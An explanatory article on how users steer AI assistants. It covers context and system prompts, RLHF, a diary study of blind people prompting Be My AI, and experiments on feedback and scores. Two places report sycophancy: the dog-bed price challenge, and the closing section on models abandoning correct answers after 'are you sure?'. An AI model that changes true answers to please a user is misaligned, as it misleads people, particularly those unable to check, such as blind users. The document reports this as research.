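# How users steer AI assistants: feedback buttons, style requests, stated goals, stated reasons and image descriptions

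## What can a user change about an assistant without retraining it?

A chat assistant is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the more specialised Be My AI, which describes photographs to blind people. Each runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. The model produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. Many of these models are vision-language models, which accept images as well as text.

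A model's reply depends on its weights, its context and chance. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them. The context is all the text and images the model receives when it writes a reply. Most assistants choose partly at random among the likely next tokens, so the same message sent twice can produce two different replies. If a user rewords a request and gets a better answer, the improvement may be due to chance.

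Users of a chat assistant have no access to the weights. Whatever they do about the next reply, they do through the context.

### The weights stay fixed during a chat

Companies set a model's weights before release and don't change them afterward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers may collect feedback from conversations and train a new version on it, but they test and release that version separately. In the meantime the model learns nothing from its users, and it can repeat a coding mistake after a hundred corrections. A correction may well work within one conversation, because it is part of the context, but it doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless the product has stored it.

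Some products store information about users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that when ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it looks the name up and uses it as context, without changing the model's weights. Keeping the weights fixed also lets a company or a government institute test a model for dangerous behaviour and expect users to get the same model.

One exception is Engram, a start-up profiled in AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, which trains existing models further on a customer organisation's own information. This changes the models' weights, but the organisation arranges it beforehand, and nobody triggers it by typing into a chat.

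An assistant can change even if each model's weights stay fixed. OpenAI, for example, regularly retires ChatGPT's models and introduces new ones. According to OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, earlier conversations can carry over to the new model, but its tone or style may differ. A phrase that reliably got short answers from the old model may therefore not get them from the new one.

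### What the context holds

Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation for Claude, compares the context to working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. The context has a size limit, which is a million tokens for most of the newer Claude models. The user's latest message is often a small part of the context.

Suppose someone photographs a box of soup mix, asks whether it would suit a person trying to gain muscle, finds the answer too long and asks for less detail. When the model starts on its second reply, the context holds, in this order:

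1. the system prompt, meaning instructions that the company running the assistant places ahead of the user's messages, along with descriptions of any tools the model can use;
2. the user's custom instructions, if the user has saved any (these are preferences that the product adds to the context of each new chat);
3. the photograph and the question about muscle;
4. the assistant's first reply, in full;
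5. the request for less detail.

The model adds each token of the second reply to the end of the list as it writes. It doesn't retain the first exchange on its own, so the program sends the earlier conversation again with every new message, and the model computes its reply from all of it. The request "less detail" would mean very little without item 4 to compare with.

Users rarely see the system prompt, but a single sentence in it can change an assistant's answers. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply current information and partly to encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. The software developer Simon Willison describes a line in the prompt for Claude 4.6 which stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office in January 2025. Without that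 line, the model would deny that he was president, because its training data stopped too early and it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic removed the line for Claude 4.7, which had learned the fact in training because its reliable knowledge ran to January 2026.

Text in the conversation can change an assistant's manner, just as it can supply facts. OpenAI's sample code for its open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) starts with a system message, followed by a developer's instruction to "Talk like a pirate!" and the user's greeting. It passes the whole sequence to the model, which writes the assistant's reply. A user who dislikes the style can object in the next message but cannot delete the developer's instruction.

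Users also can't always find out what the company put in the system prompt. Anthropic publishes one version of the core system prompt for its current models, the one for some chats with web search turned off, and keeps the other versions private. Willison notes that the published text also omits the tool descriptions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but that promise doesn't cover other kinds of hidden instructions.

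### The slower route, through training

A user can also give binary feedback, a verdict with two values, by clicking or typing. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in many assistants sends the company a record that it may use to train later models, but normally adds nothing to the conversation. Typing "not helpful" into the chat adds those words to the context, which the model uses to compute its next reply.

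Users send some signals to the company without meaning to. *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* (Luera, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "user-guided interactions", which a person makes deliberately, from implicit ones, such as when a system infers satisfaction from a user's choice of words or from a delay. A button click is deliberate, but its effect is just as hard for the user to observe as that of an implicit signal.

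Nobody edits weights by hand to reflect a rating. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins with people, often paid annotators, who compare two or more replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a message and a reply and returns a single number, a score $r$. In the standard version, training adjusts the scores of replies A and B to fit this rule:

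$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. If reply A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent. The assistant's model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so it can't be used directly in a formula that compares two. Any effect reaches a released model long after the person who clicked has finished the conversation.

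### Five techniques

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) taught a group of blind people five ways to shape the answers they got from Be My AI. The researchers adapted these techniques from general work on prompting (wording requests to a model) to suit short exchanges on a phone. Some of the techniques have misleading names, so the table gives a plainer name first.

| Technique | What the user does | Example in the study | Name in the study |
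|---|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Gives a positive or negative verdict on a reply | "Helpful/Not helpful." | Binary feedback |
| Style prompt | Asks for a manner of answering, such as a length, tone or reading level | "More/Less detail." | Zero-shot style prompting |
| Goal-stating prompt | Says what they are trying to achieve | "I want to gain muscle. Is this a good option of food?" | Zero-shot intention prompting |
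| Reason-stating prompt | Says why they want or do not want something | The user only cares about finding the soup box, so the assistant should not mention other items | Chain-of-thought prompting |
| Image-as-text prompt | Describes in words what an image or object looks like | A request to find keys with a keychain "that is green, round, and with raised letters" | Image-as-text prompting |

"Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no worked examples for the model to copy. The last technique, describing the object, was a substitute. The researchers had wanted participants to supply their own examples, but Be My AI did not support this. Luera and colleagues distinguish a prompt, which is a request for a task, from an input, which is the material for that task. A photograph of a room is an input and "where are my keys?" is a prompt. A description of the keychain is partly both, because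 it makes the request more specific and gives the model information that the photograph may not make clear.

"Chain-of-thought" is the name most likely to mislead. Researchers ordinarily use it for a request that the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and the stock wording is "Let's think step by step". Each written step becomes part of the context, so the model computes its final answer from the working as well as the question. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length without any such request. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues replaced the stock wording with what they considered a more natural form, in which the user supplies the reasons and the model need not write out any. They also grouped it in their analysis with decomposition prompting, where the user splits a task into smaller questions. An experiment in which a model does better at arithmetic by writing out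 its steps is therefore not evidence that a user's reasons will improve the description of a shelf.

The study's own example is also harder to interpret because it combines a reason (only the soup matters) with an order (leave the rest out). If the next reply mentions only soup, the order alone could explain it. A clearer case came from a participant who asked about cups of liquid near the soup because she did not want to spill anything. Her reason adds information missing from the question, namely that a full cup at the edge of the table matters more than an empty one behind the box.

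Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues generalised "intention prompting" from emotion prompting, which adds phrases with psychological weight to a request, such as a remark that the answer matters a great deal to the person asking. That remark doesn't clarify what the person wants to know. In the lab, the researchers suggested that someone asking about the nutrition facts on a package might add "I'm trying to control sugar intake", which gives the model a basis for choosing what to report. In their account, an ideal system would then leave out the calcium. Because the two kinds of prompt provide such different information, experiments on emotional appeals are weak evidence about intention prompting.

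### What counts as a change

The claim that a technique "changes the output" can mean several things, which need different tests. Form is the easiest to check, meaning the length, order, tone or layout of the reply. If a user asks for less detail, a word count shows whether the reply got shorter. Content, meaning what the reply mentions, is hard to separate from form because a shorter description has to leave something out. A user who cannot see a photograph being described has no easy way to know what was left out.

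A reply can have the requested length and subject and still be wrong. One participant in the study asked Be My AI about a dog bed in a supermarket and was told it cost $699.90. He asked whether the price was actually $69.99. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that Be My AI gave correct information after challenges like this, but they could not tell whether it had checked the image again or merely agreed with the user. Mere agreement would be sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. Here it would have produced the right answer only because the user was right, so a fair test would need some users to propose a wrong price.

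A user can still fail at a task when every sentence in the assistant's reply is accurate. Be My AI tended to give positions relative to the picture, such as the top left of the image, and participants who could not see the frame found that hard to act on. Another participant wanted directions for using a razor and took three photographs of the box, but none showed the instructions, so rewording the question could not have helped. A user's approval also doesn't establish that the task went well. A participant looking for an exit door gave the verdict "helpful" although she had not found the door from the app's replies alone.

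## What happened when people were taught all five techniques?

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues taught the five techniques to 11 blind people in a laboratory, then collected their conversations with Be My AI over ten days of daily life. The participants mostly asked questions. They kept using the techniques that resembled ordinary talk, but rarely described objects in words, the technique nearly all of them had liked in the lab.

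### The lab, the diary and the interview

The researchers recruited participants through a mailing list of people who had taken part in their earlier studies, through the National Federation of the Blind and by word of mouth. Thirteen people enrolled and two dropped out after the lab visit. The researchers call the other 11 P1 to P11. They were aged 25 to 57; four were totally blind and seven were legally blind, a category that includes people with some sight. None reported extensive knowledge of AI, although most had used Be My Eyes, the app that contains Be My AI. Each received $300 for an estimated 15 hours of work.

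The lab visit consisted of five tasks:

1. reading an error message on a laptop, with no technique, to get used to the app;
2. finding the exit door in an unfamiliar hallway, with binary feedback and style prompts;
3. finding the nutrition facts on a box of soup mix, with goal-stating prompts;
4. finding the same box somewhere in the lab, with reason-stating prompts;
5. finding a personal item, such as keys, that the researchers had deliberately misplaced, with image-as-text prompts.

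Most of the techniques had their own task, so a participant who liked describing her keys may have liked it partly because the search for them went well.

Be My AI kept no preferences from one conversation to the next. The researchers told participants this but asked them to use the techniques as if the app could remember, to learn which preferences people would want a better system to store. The drawback is that participants typed some of their messages with a product in mind that did not exist.

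The diary began a day or two after the lab visit. For three days the researchers suggested things to try, such as household objects, poor lighting and unfamiliar places. After that, participants chose their own uses, and the researchers told them to submit at least 25 conversations and experiment with ways of guiding the app. Participants noted their goal for each conversation, whether they knew the place and whether time was short. Within two weeks of the diary, the researchers interviewed each participant remotely and went through five or six of their conversations in detail.

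This produced 418 conversations, 55 from the lab and 363 from the diaries. The researchers have published 408 of them, leaving out ten at participants' request. The *Ask & Prompt Dataset*, from the IAM Lab at the University of Maryland, has a folder for each participant with the photographs, the text of each conversation and the researchers' annotations.

### Short questions and long replies

In the median diary conversation, the participant wrote 10 words in total and the app wrote 160. The lab medians were 20 and 242. The researchers counted words because they had no good way to measure time. Some people typed and others dictated, and their screen readers (software that reads text aloud) ran at different speeds.

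Much of this imbalance comes from the app's design. Be My AI describes a photograph as soon as it arrives, and users cannot send a question with the first one. Six participants considered this a critical limitation. P6, who was looking for her keys, complained that she had a question in mind before she took the picture, and P10 wanted to ask how much protein a product contained without listening to everything else on the label. A good part of the steering in the study was therefore an attempt to fix a description the user had not requested. Users would need to do less of this if the assistant accepted a question with the first photograph.

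In 38 diary conversations (about 10 per cent), the participant wrote nothing, and in nearly all of these the opening description had met their goal. Opening descriptions also seem to have reduced the need to ask the simplest question, what an object was. In an older sample of 495 questions that blind people had sent with photographs to human helpers, 44 per cent were requests to identify an object. Only 9 per cent of diary conversations included such a request, while 40 per cent included a request for more description and 20 per cent a request to read text.

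When participants did write, they usually asked questions. On average, 75 per cent of a participant's diary conversations contained at least one question, compared with 77 per cent in the lab, where the researchers had told people to practise the techniques. During the exit-door task, which was meant to get participants to judge the app's reply, P2 asked "Where is the exit sign?" P3 compared her use of the app to searching on Google. She said of customising, "I don't think it will come natural", but added that she was willing to get used to it.

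The researchers did not count a plain question as a technique, so the study's figures for customisation leave out the most common way people directed the app. P2's question, for example, changed the app's task from describing a hallway in general to looking for one sign, which a "not helpful" rating could not have done.

### Where people customised

Participants used some technique beyond a plain question in a little over half of the diary conversations, either one from the lab or one of their own. They customised in 74 per cent of professional conversations and 52 per cent of leisure ones. The researchers had not expected the higher rate in professional conversations, since leisure would seem to leave more room for experiment.

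The professional figure is based on at most 24 conversations, since leisure accounted for 93.4 per cent of those in the diaries. Each professional conversation therefore moves the rate by about four percentage points. Only seven participants had jobs, so two or three who habitually customised could account for the whole difference.

Other comparisons use slightly larger samples. Participants customised 55 per cent of conversations in familiar environments and 34 per cent in unfamiliar ones, though at most 44 conversations took place in unfamiliar environments. They did so more often around people they knew (60 per cent) than alone (49 per cent). Whether they were indoors or outdoors made almost no difference.

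Customising was slightly less common when people were in a hurry, at 46 per cent compared with 54 per cent when they were not. People in a hurry have the most to gain from a short reply, but asking for one takes another message, and by then the long reply has already arrived. P11, a lawyer who had been checking his clothes before going out, suggested a "hurry button". With it on, he would have been content to hear only that there was no stain.

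### Verdicts and style requests

The table gives the researchers' counts for each technique. It also includes splitting a task into parts, which the researchers grouped with prompts that state a reason, although participants used it far more than those prompts. Some cells describe use in words because the researchers gave no number of people.

| Technique | In the lab | In the diary | Reception |
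|---|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | 8 gave a positive verdict | 6 made limited use of it | 6 preferred not to use it in the lab |
| Style prompt | 6 tried it | 6 used it, with other instructions | 4 said they would use it as a filter |
| Goal-stating prompt | 9 practised it | Often used to ask for suggestions | 8 favoured it in the final interview |
| Reason-stating prompt | 5 tried it | Rare, apart from P11 | The hardest to grasp, in the researchers' view |
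| Splitting a task into parts | 3 did this when asked for reasons | 9 used it | 8 favoured it in the final interview |
| Image-as-text prompt | 10 practised it | 6.61 per cent of conversations | 10 liked it in the lab |

Binary feedback was the easiest technique to use and the least informative. In the hallway, P3 gave the feedback "helpful" despite not having found the door from the app's replies alone. The researchers suspect that people wanted to be positive about a technology they were testing. P5 objected to the one-word format: "if I just say helpful, okay, helpful on what?"

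In the diaries, people often answered that objection by adding a reason. P8 photographed the view from her aeroplane seat and received an accurate description. She wrote back that she was amazed to learn that another plane was parked next to hers and that she appreciated the details. The app replied that it was glad to have helped, and the conversation ended after two rounds (a round is one user contribution and the reply to it). Five participants gave their feedback at the end of a conversation, as P8 did. This feedback couldn't change any later replies, because the conversation was over and the app carried nothing over to the next chat. P11 said that such remarks were not always planned and that the system "would just evoke a natural response". Much of the binary feedback in the diaries looks more like courtesy than an attempt to steer the app.

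Style prompts, by contrast, were followed by a reply they could affect. The researchers had suggested "less details" and "more details", and three of the six people who tried this in the lab soon added something more specific. P8 wrote, "Less details,.. just tell me what is very close to me". In her diary, P10 repeatedly used the formula "Tell me only about ... and nothing else around it". This formula tells the model what to leave out, which a simple request for less detail doesn't, so it is as much an instruction about content as about style.

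P2 found style prompts intuitive and likened them to dealing with a long-winded person. P3 had the most obvious use for them, because she had used Be My AI for months and thought that it "gives way too much information sometimes". She welcomed them in the lab as a remedy but then did not use one in her diary. The researchers attributed this to unfamiliarity, which is plausible given what she had said about habit, but her case also suggests that enthusiasm in a lab is a poor guide to later use.

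### Goals, reasons and smaller questions

Participants tended to turn their goals into factual questions. In the nutrition task, P6 first said that she wanted fewer carbohydrates and more protein, then asked how many grams of protein the product contained. After guidance from the researchers, she changed this to "I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?" The new question asks the model to judge the food, instead of asking for a number she would have to judge herself. The model can take the whole label into account, but it can also judge badly, and she may never hear the number.

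At first, P10 saw no need to state a goal. She was trying to eat less sodium and said she would simply ask how much sodium was in the packet. P11 was reluctant too, and both doubted that the app could infer what they wanted. By the end of the diary, both had used goal-stating prompts repeatedly and named them among their favourites. P11's goal stayed in the context after he stated it once, and he noticed that it still shaped the replies to later photographs in the same conversation. He called this "a big time saver".

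In other diaries, people still left out their goals. P8 was deciding whether to wear high heels to a concert but asked only whether it was wet outside. A correct answer could still leave out a gravel path or a flight of steps. She noticed this herself in the interview and reworded the prompt. When people did state a goal outright, they often wanted advice. P6, for example, photographed her kitchen, said she wanted to remodel it and asked for suggestions.

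Participants had the most trouble with reason-stating prompts. Even after explanations and examples, four of them fell back on style prompts, goals or plain questions. P11 was the exception in the diaries. In one five-round conversation, he used screenshots to find out what his vacuum cleaner had done, and guided the app to combine the colour coding, battery level and room labels. This is closer to the usual sense of chain-of-thought prompting than anything the researchers had taught, because he led the model through intermediate observations to a conclusion. The researchers attribute his skill to long experience with Be My AI and other AI systems.

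Other people took a simpler approach to hard tasks and broke them into questions. Three had already done so in the lab, where P9 asked where the soup was and what objects were around it. Nine did so in their diaries. P2, who was looking for a box of food, asked "From top to bottom which shelf is it located on", then where it was from left to right, and whether anything stood in front of it. P9 asked descriptive questions about a piece of dough to judge whether it was ready. She said she had talked to sighted volunteers the same way when they didn't know the situation.

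Participants asked series of narrow questions for different reasons. P7, who did this in most of his diary conversations, used it to redirect the app when its replies drifted from his goal. P11 started after the app left out parts of an image that it treated as inappropriate, because narrow questions left less to the app's own filtering. P9 admitted that the method took time but called it "the only way" to be sure that a reply was completely correct. That claim is too strong, because although narrow questions make omissions easier to catch, a model that has misread the photograph may repeat the same mistake in all of its answers.

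### Describing what an object looks like

Ten of the 11 participants said in the lab that they liked image-as-text prompts and expected to use them. P10 imagined picking out her own cane, by the charm she had attached, at a conference of 5,000 blind people. But the technique appeared in only 24 of the 363 diary conversations (6.61 per cent).

When participants did use it, they used it to single something out. P11 had two similar bottles in front of him and told the app that the sanitiser was the one with the blue cap. P8 identified herself in a photograph as "the woman in the blue and white striped dress", then named her shoes and earrings one at a time to check that each looked right. Both already knew the detail they used to make the identification.

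People often did not know what the object they wanted looked like. P2 was looking for a Pop-Tart on a shelf and could say only that it was "maybe strawberry flavor". In the interview she was willing to improve the prompt but had no visual details to add. P3, the only person who had not practised the technique in the lab, was unsure what her own keychain looked like. The researchers think people used the technique so little because it required them to recall visual details, and these examples support that explanation. The lab task had also suited the technique unusually well because participants were searching for something they had brought with them, while in daily life naming the object was often enough.

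The researchers suggest letting users supply example photographs, because a person can photograph a keychain without knowing its colour. Participants could not try this in Be My AI, so the study provides no evidence on whether they would have used it more.

### Habits that participants invented

Some participants told the app what they were about to do in the next photograph. Before sending one with her hand in view, P2 wrote "I'm gonna take a picture of me touching a bottle", and asked the app to tell her whether to move left, right, up or down. The researchers had not taught this and regard it as a new technique. It uses her hand, whose position she could feel, as the reference point instead of the frame of the photograph, which she could not see. In the interviews, she and others asked for directions of this kind, such as "to the left of your hand", while P11 preferred directions relative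 to a familiar object such as his laptop.

P9 dealt with the same problem by mentioning her blindness. She asked what objects were around the thing she wanted, "because I'm blind and can't see what is framed in the photo". The next reply described the nearby items and their positions more fully. The researchers were surprised that the statement made a difference in an app made for blind people, and they did not know whether Be My AI had a system prompt that already covered this. But P9 also asked directly about the surrounding objects, and that request alone might have produced the same reply.

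Some participants included a lot of background in their requests, believing, as P2 put it, that the more you give the system, the more it gives back. Others challenged replies that seemed wrong, as P7 did with the price of the dog bed.

### Did the techniques help?

Participants judged whether each of their conversations had succeeded, and most of the time they thought it had. To look for patterns, the researchers used k-means clustering, a method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups so that each item lies close to its group's average. They sorted the diary conversations into three groups based on how many rounds each had and whether the participant reported success.

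| Group | Conversations | Median rounds (range) | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 286 | 2 (1–7) | Successful |
| Short to medium | 53 | 3 (1–9) | Unsuccessful |
| Long | 24 | 10.5 (8–21) | Mixed |

The researchers' findings came from comparing the groups, not from the split between successes and failures, because success was one of the two facts used to form the groups. The long conversations contained the most techniques, with a median of two and a maximum of eight. The 53 unsuccessful conversations contained few, and all of them came from five people.

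In many of those five people's conversations, the camera had missed what they needed, as with P6's razor instructions, so their not customising may not explain why they failed. P9 tried many angles and distances with a bottle and asked the app how to improve the photograph, without success. The app's photography advice was generic, such as to hold the camera steady. When information was missing from a photograph or unreadable, taking more photographs solved the problem in 66 per cent of cases. The model couldn't handle some other requests, such as P6's question about the dimensions of her sofa.

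The long conversations are just as hard to interpret. P2 spent ten rounds looking for ranch dressing in her refrigerator, splitting up the task and adding background, and she found it. Her techniques may have helped. It is equally possible that she used so many because the search was hard, and that she would have found the bottle anyway by taking more pictures. A long conversation also has more room for techniques than a short one. The comparison between work and leisure has the same problem, because tasks at work may have been harder.

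Self-reported success misses the errors that people don't notice. P10 rejected an expiry date of February 2024 on a bag of salad because she knew it couldn't be that old. A few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check. P10 said she would ask about a colour several times to see whether the answer stayed the same. If she did so within one conversation, the earlier answers would be in the context, so agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. For medicines and other high-stakes items, participants preferred to ask a sighted person.

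Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues wanted to learn how people try to control such an app, and they had no control condition, meaning a matching set of conversations without the techniques. They also name the app's lack of memory as a limitation. One participant, P9, asked about colour, marbling and marinade whenever she photographed meat, and hoped a future system would remember this after one request. Because the app had no memory, the ten-day study cannot show whether people would put more effort into customising if they had to do it only once. The researchers kept the diary short partly because they expected the repetition to tire people.

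Replies vary by chance, so a researcher measuring a technique's effect would have to send the same photograph and question several times with the technique and several times without it, then have a sighted person check the replies. The published photographs and messages would be a good place to start. For example, the researcher could delete P9's remark about being blind, keep her request for the surrounding objects, and see whether the descriptions get shorter.

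## Does praise or criticism change the next reply?

Typed praise or criticism can change the next reply, but clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down normally can't. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes the buttons as a way for members of an organisation to submit feedback to Anthropic. It mentions no effect on the current conversation, so a user who wants a different answer straight away is better off typing the complaint.

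### How much a bare verdict leaves open

In the earlier example of whether a soup mix would suit a person trying to gain muscle, the assistant might describe the box, list the ingredients, give the protein per serving and recommend the soup. The user might object to the length, the order, the recommendation or a misread number. If there are eight equally likely faults, a model that is told only "not helpful" and picks one to fix has a one in eight chance of being right. "Not helpful, too long" identifies the fault but not what to cut, so the next reply may keep the colour of the box and drop the protein. A full correction, such as "Too long. Just tell me the grams of protein and whether that's a lot", identifies both the fault and what to keep.

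Real models don't guess at random, and they can change several things at once. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures what each extra piece of information adds. The researchers started with good answers to hard questions, many about software, maths and logic, and had a model plant one error in each answer, such as naming the wrong programming library. They then asked two models to improve the answers, and another model compared each revision with the correct fix.

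| What the feedback contained | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, only the request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The bare verdict helped a little, but the test covered only 400 answers, so Gemini's gain of about 3 points may be partly chance. The errors were also ones a model can find by checking its own work, whereas rereading an answer won't reveal that the user wanted only the protein.

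In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks with requirements that were hard to guess. They measured the share of requirements missed in the first attempt that the best later attempt met. This share was 36.5 per cent when models started afresh each time without feedback, and 34.4 per cent when they were told only that they had failed, so knowing they had failed helped no more than trying again. Critiques from a model that knew the requirements raised the share to 73.8 per cent, but it was only 36.8 per cent with critiques from a model that didn't know them.

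Programming gave a different result for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The bare verdict raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points compared with the same number of independent attempts. Yen and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to work out why its code had failed. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the verdict changed the success rate by at most 3.3 points.

Models can also ignore specific criticism. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions, and it judged that 22 per cent dealt with none of the feedback and 44 per cent with all of it. In one task, GPT-5.2 played a side-hustle adviser that was supposed to decline off-topic questions. It was criticised for answering one about painting, but in each later attempt it answered again and changed only the side hustle it recommended. Some revisions dealt with every criticism but still failed because they broke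 something that had been right.

More detailed feedback doesn't always help, either. On the puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking did steadily worse as the feedback became more informative, but only with a chain-of-thought prompt.

### Criticism in real conversations

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two collections of real chats. People in the LMSYS collection mostly came to compare models, while people in WildChat got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Besides praise, the researchers distinguished four kinds of criticism:

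- rewording the request, as in "By house, I mean apartments, not condo";
- saying that the reply is wrong, without a correction;
- saying that the reply is wrong and how to correct it;
- asking for information that the reply left out.

They labelled about a hundred conversations by hand. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and in 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, it appeared in 24 of 25 messages in LMSYS and 85 of 86 in WildChat. Nearly all of it was negative. These shares are high partly because the definition of feedback is broad, and probably also because satisfied users stop writing.

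Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of the criticism improves replies. They collected exchanges in which a user had criticised a reply, and had GPT-4o mini write two new replies to each original request, one from the request alone and one from the request, the failed reply and the criticism. A reward model scored both replies, and the higher-scoring one counted as better. The researchers also compared the original assistant's second reply, written after the criticism, with its first. They ran each comparison twice, once with the criticism in the reward model's input and once without it.

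| Comparison | Collection | Win rate with the criticism in the input | Win rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini's reply using the criticism, against its fresh reply | LMSYS | 48% | 19% |
| | WildChat | 44% | 9% |
| Original assistant's second reply, against its first | LMSYS | 58% | 25% |
| | WildChat | 74% | 29% |

The two columns cover the same replies, judged by different standards. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with cheese, and then says it should be vegan. A judge shown only the first request has no reason to prefer the vegan recipe and may mark it down for being plain, while a judge shown both messages can rule out any recipe that isn't vegan. The user wrote both messages, so the column that includes the criticism is the better guide to whether complaining worked. The other column matters more to a company deciding whether to train on such replies.

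Even by the more favourable standard, the second reply in LMSYS won only 58 per cent of the time. The assistants were weak by today's standards. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, wrote the replies in just over half of the LMSYS conversations, and the WildChat assistants were GPT models from 2023.

More surprisingly, GPT-4o mini did no better with the criticism than without it. The failed reply may have been a bad starting point. Liu and colleagues didn't try leaving it out and putting the criticism into a reworded request, as a user does when they open a new chat and ask more precisely.

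Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the way replies are judged can hide the benefit of criticism. In 1,000 exchanges from real conversations, they found that criticism raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Yet a judge model that compared whole replies without access to the criticism tended to prefer those written without it. When only the reply that used the criticism had fixed the problem, the judge chose that reply in 34 per cent of cases for Gemini and 54 per cent for Qwen.

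This is good evidence that judges miss real corrections, but the figures for problems fixed in real conversations are not very reliable. Human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem was fixed. Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The researchers also left out criticism that reflected one person's taste, such as the request for a vegan recipe. This removed about half of what they had collected, even though users often give assistants this kind of criticism.

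### Scores without explanations

A user who types only "helpful" or "not helpful" after each attempt is in effect scoring it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve with scores as its only feedback. They gave GPT-4.1 a hundred puzzles that required combining four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, their program added the attempt and its scores to the context, along with an instruction that alternated between trying something new and building on the best attempts.

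After 50 scored attempts, the model had solved 90 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 49 per cent when its attempts were independent and 47 per cent when it criticised its own answers in words. GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself, rating each step from 0 to 3 for how likely it was to lead to 24. The model did worse when all the scores were set to zero.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, got nearly the opposite result. They had Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, make repeated attempts at programming problems and simulated science tasks, with its earlier attempts and their scores in the context. It improved about as much when the scores were reversed, random or removed as when they were true. They also gave six models a fixed set of earlier attempts at programming problems. A model both improved on its results without earlier attempts and did better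 with true scores than with false ones in only 14 of 360 cases.

Song's model was more capable than most of those that Kwon and colleagues tested, and its puzzle answers were scored step by step instead of as a whole. The kind of task can't fully explain the conflicting results, because both groups used the same simulated science tasks and still disagreed about whether the scores mattered. In any case, few people would rate 50 attempts at one question.

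Seeing its earlier attempts made the model much more likely to repeat them. When Kwon and colleagues put ten of Qwen-3.5-9B's programs in the context without scores, the share of new programs that matched one of them rose from 16 to 34 per cent. With scores attached, the share was about 30 per cent, and telling the model not to repeat the earlier programs did not change that. An assistant's failed replies also stay in the context of a chat, so after several of them a user may do better to start a new chat than to type "not helpful" again. This evidence comes from a small model writing code, however.

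### Objecting to a correct answer

Users sometimes object to a correct answer, and the model may then change it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which ten models changed an average of 46 per cent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" That figure includes both right answers abandoned and wrong answers corrected.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" He counted separately how often the models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens before settling on a final answer, it abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3 per cent of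 its wrong answers, so the short limit hid most of the benefit of objecting.

If $a$ is the share of answers that were right at first, $k$ the share of right answers abandoned and $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected, the change in accuracy is:

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

Qwen3-4B first got 660 of 1,000 questions right. After the objection, it got about 90 of those wrong and corrected about 147 of the other 340, a net gain of 57 questions, or 5.7 percentage points. Objecting to every answer raises accuracy only if the initial accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and $k$ is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. Here that threshold is 76 per cent. At the same rates, a model that first got 900 questions right would lose about 122 and correct only 43.

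The rates vary with the questions. On an easier science test, Qwen3-4B started at 86 per cent accuracy, abandoned only 3.6 per cent of its right answers and still improved. Users also don't object to every answer. When they have good reason to doubt a reply, it is more likely to be wrong, so objecting is more likely to help.

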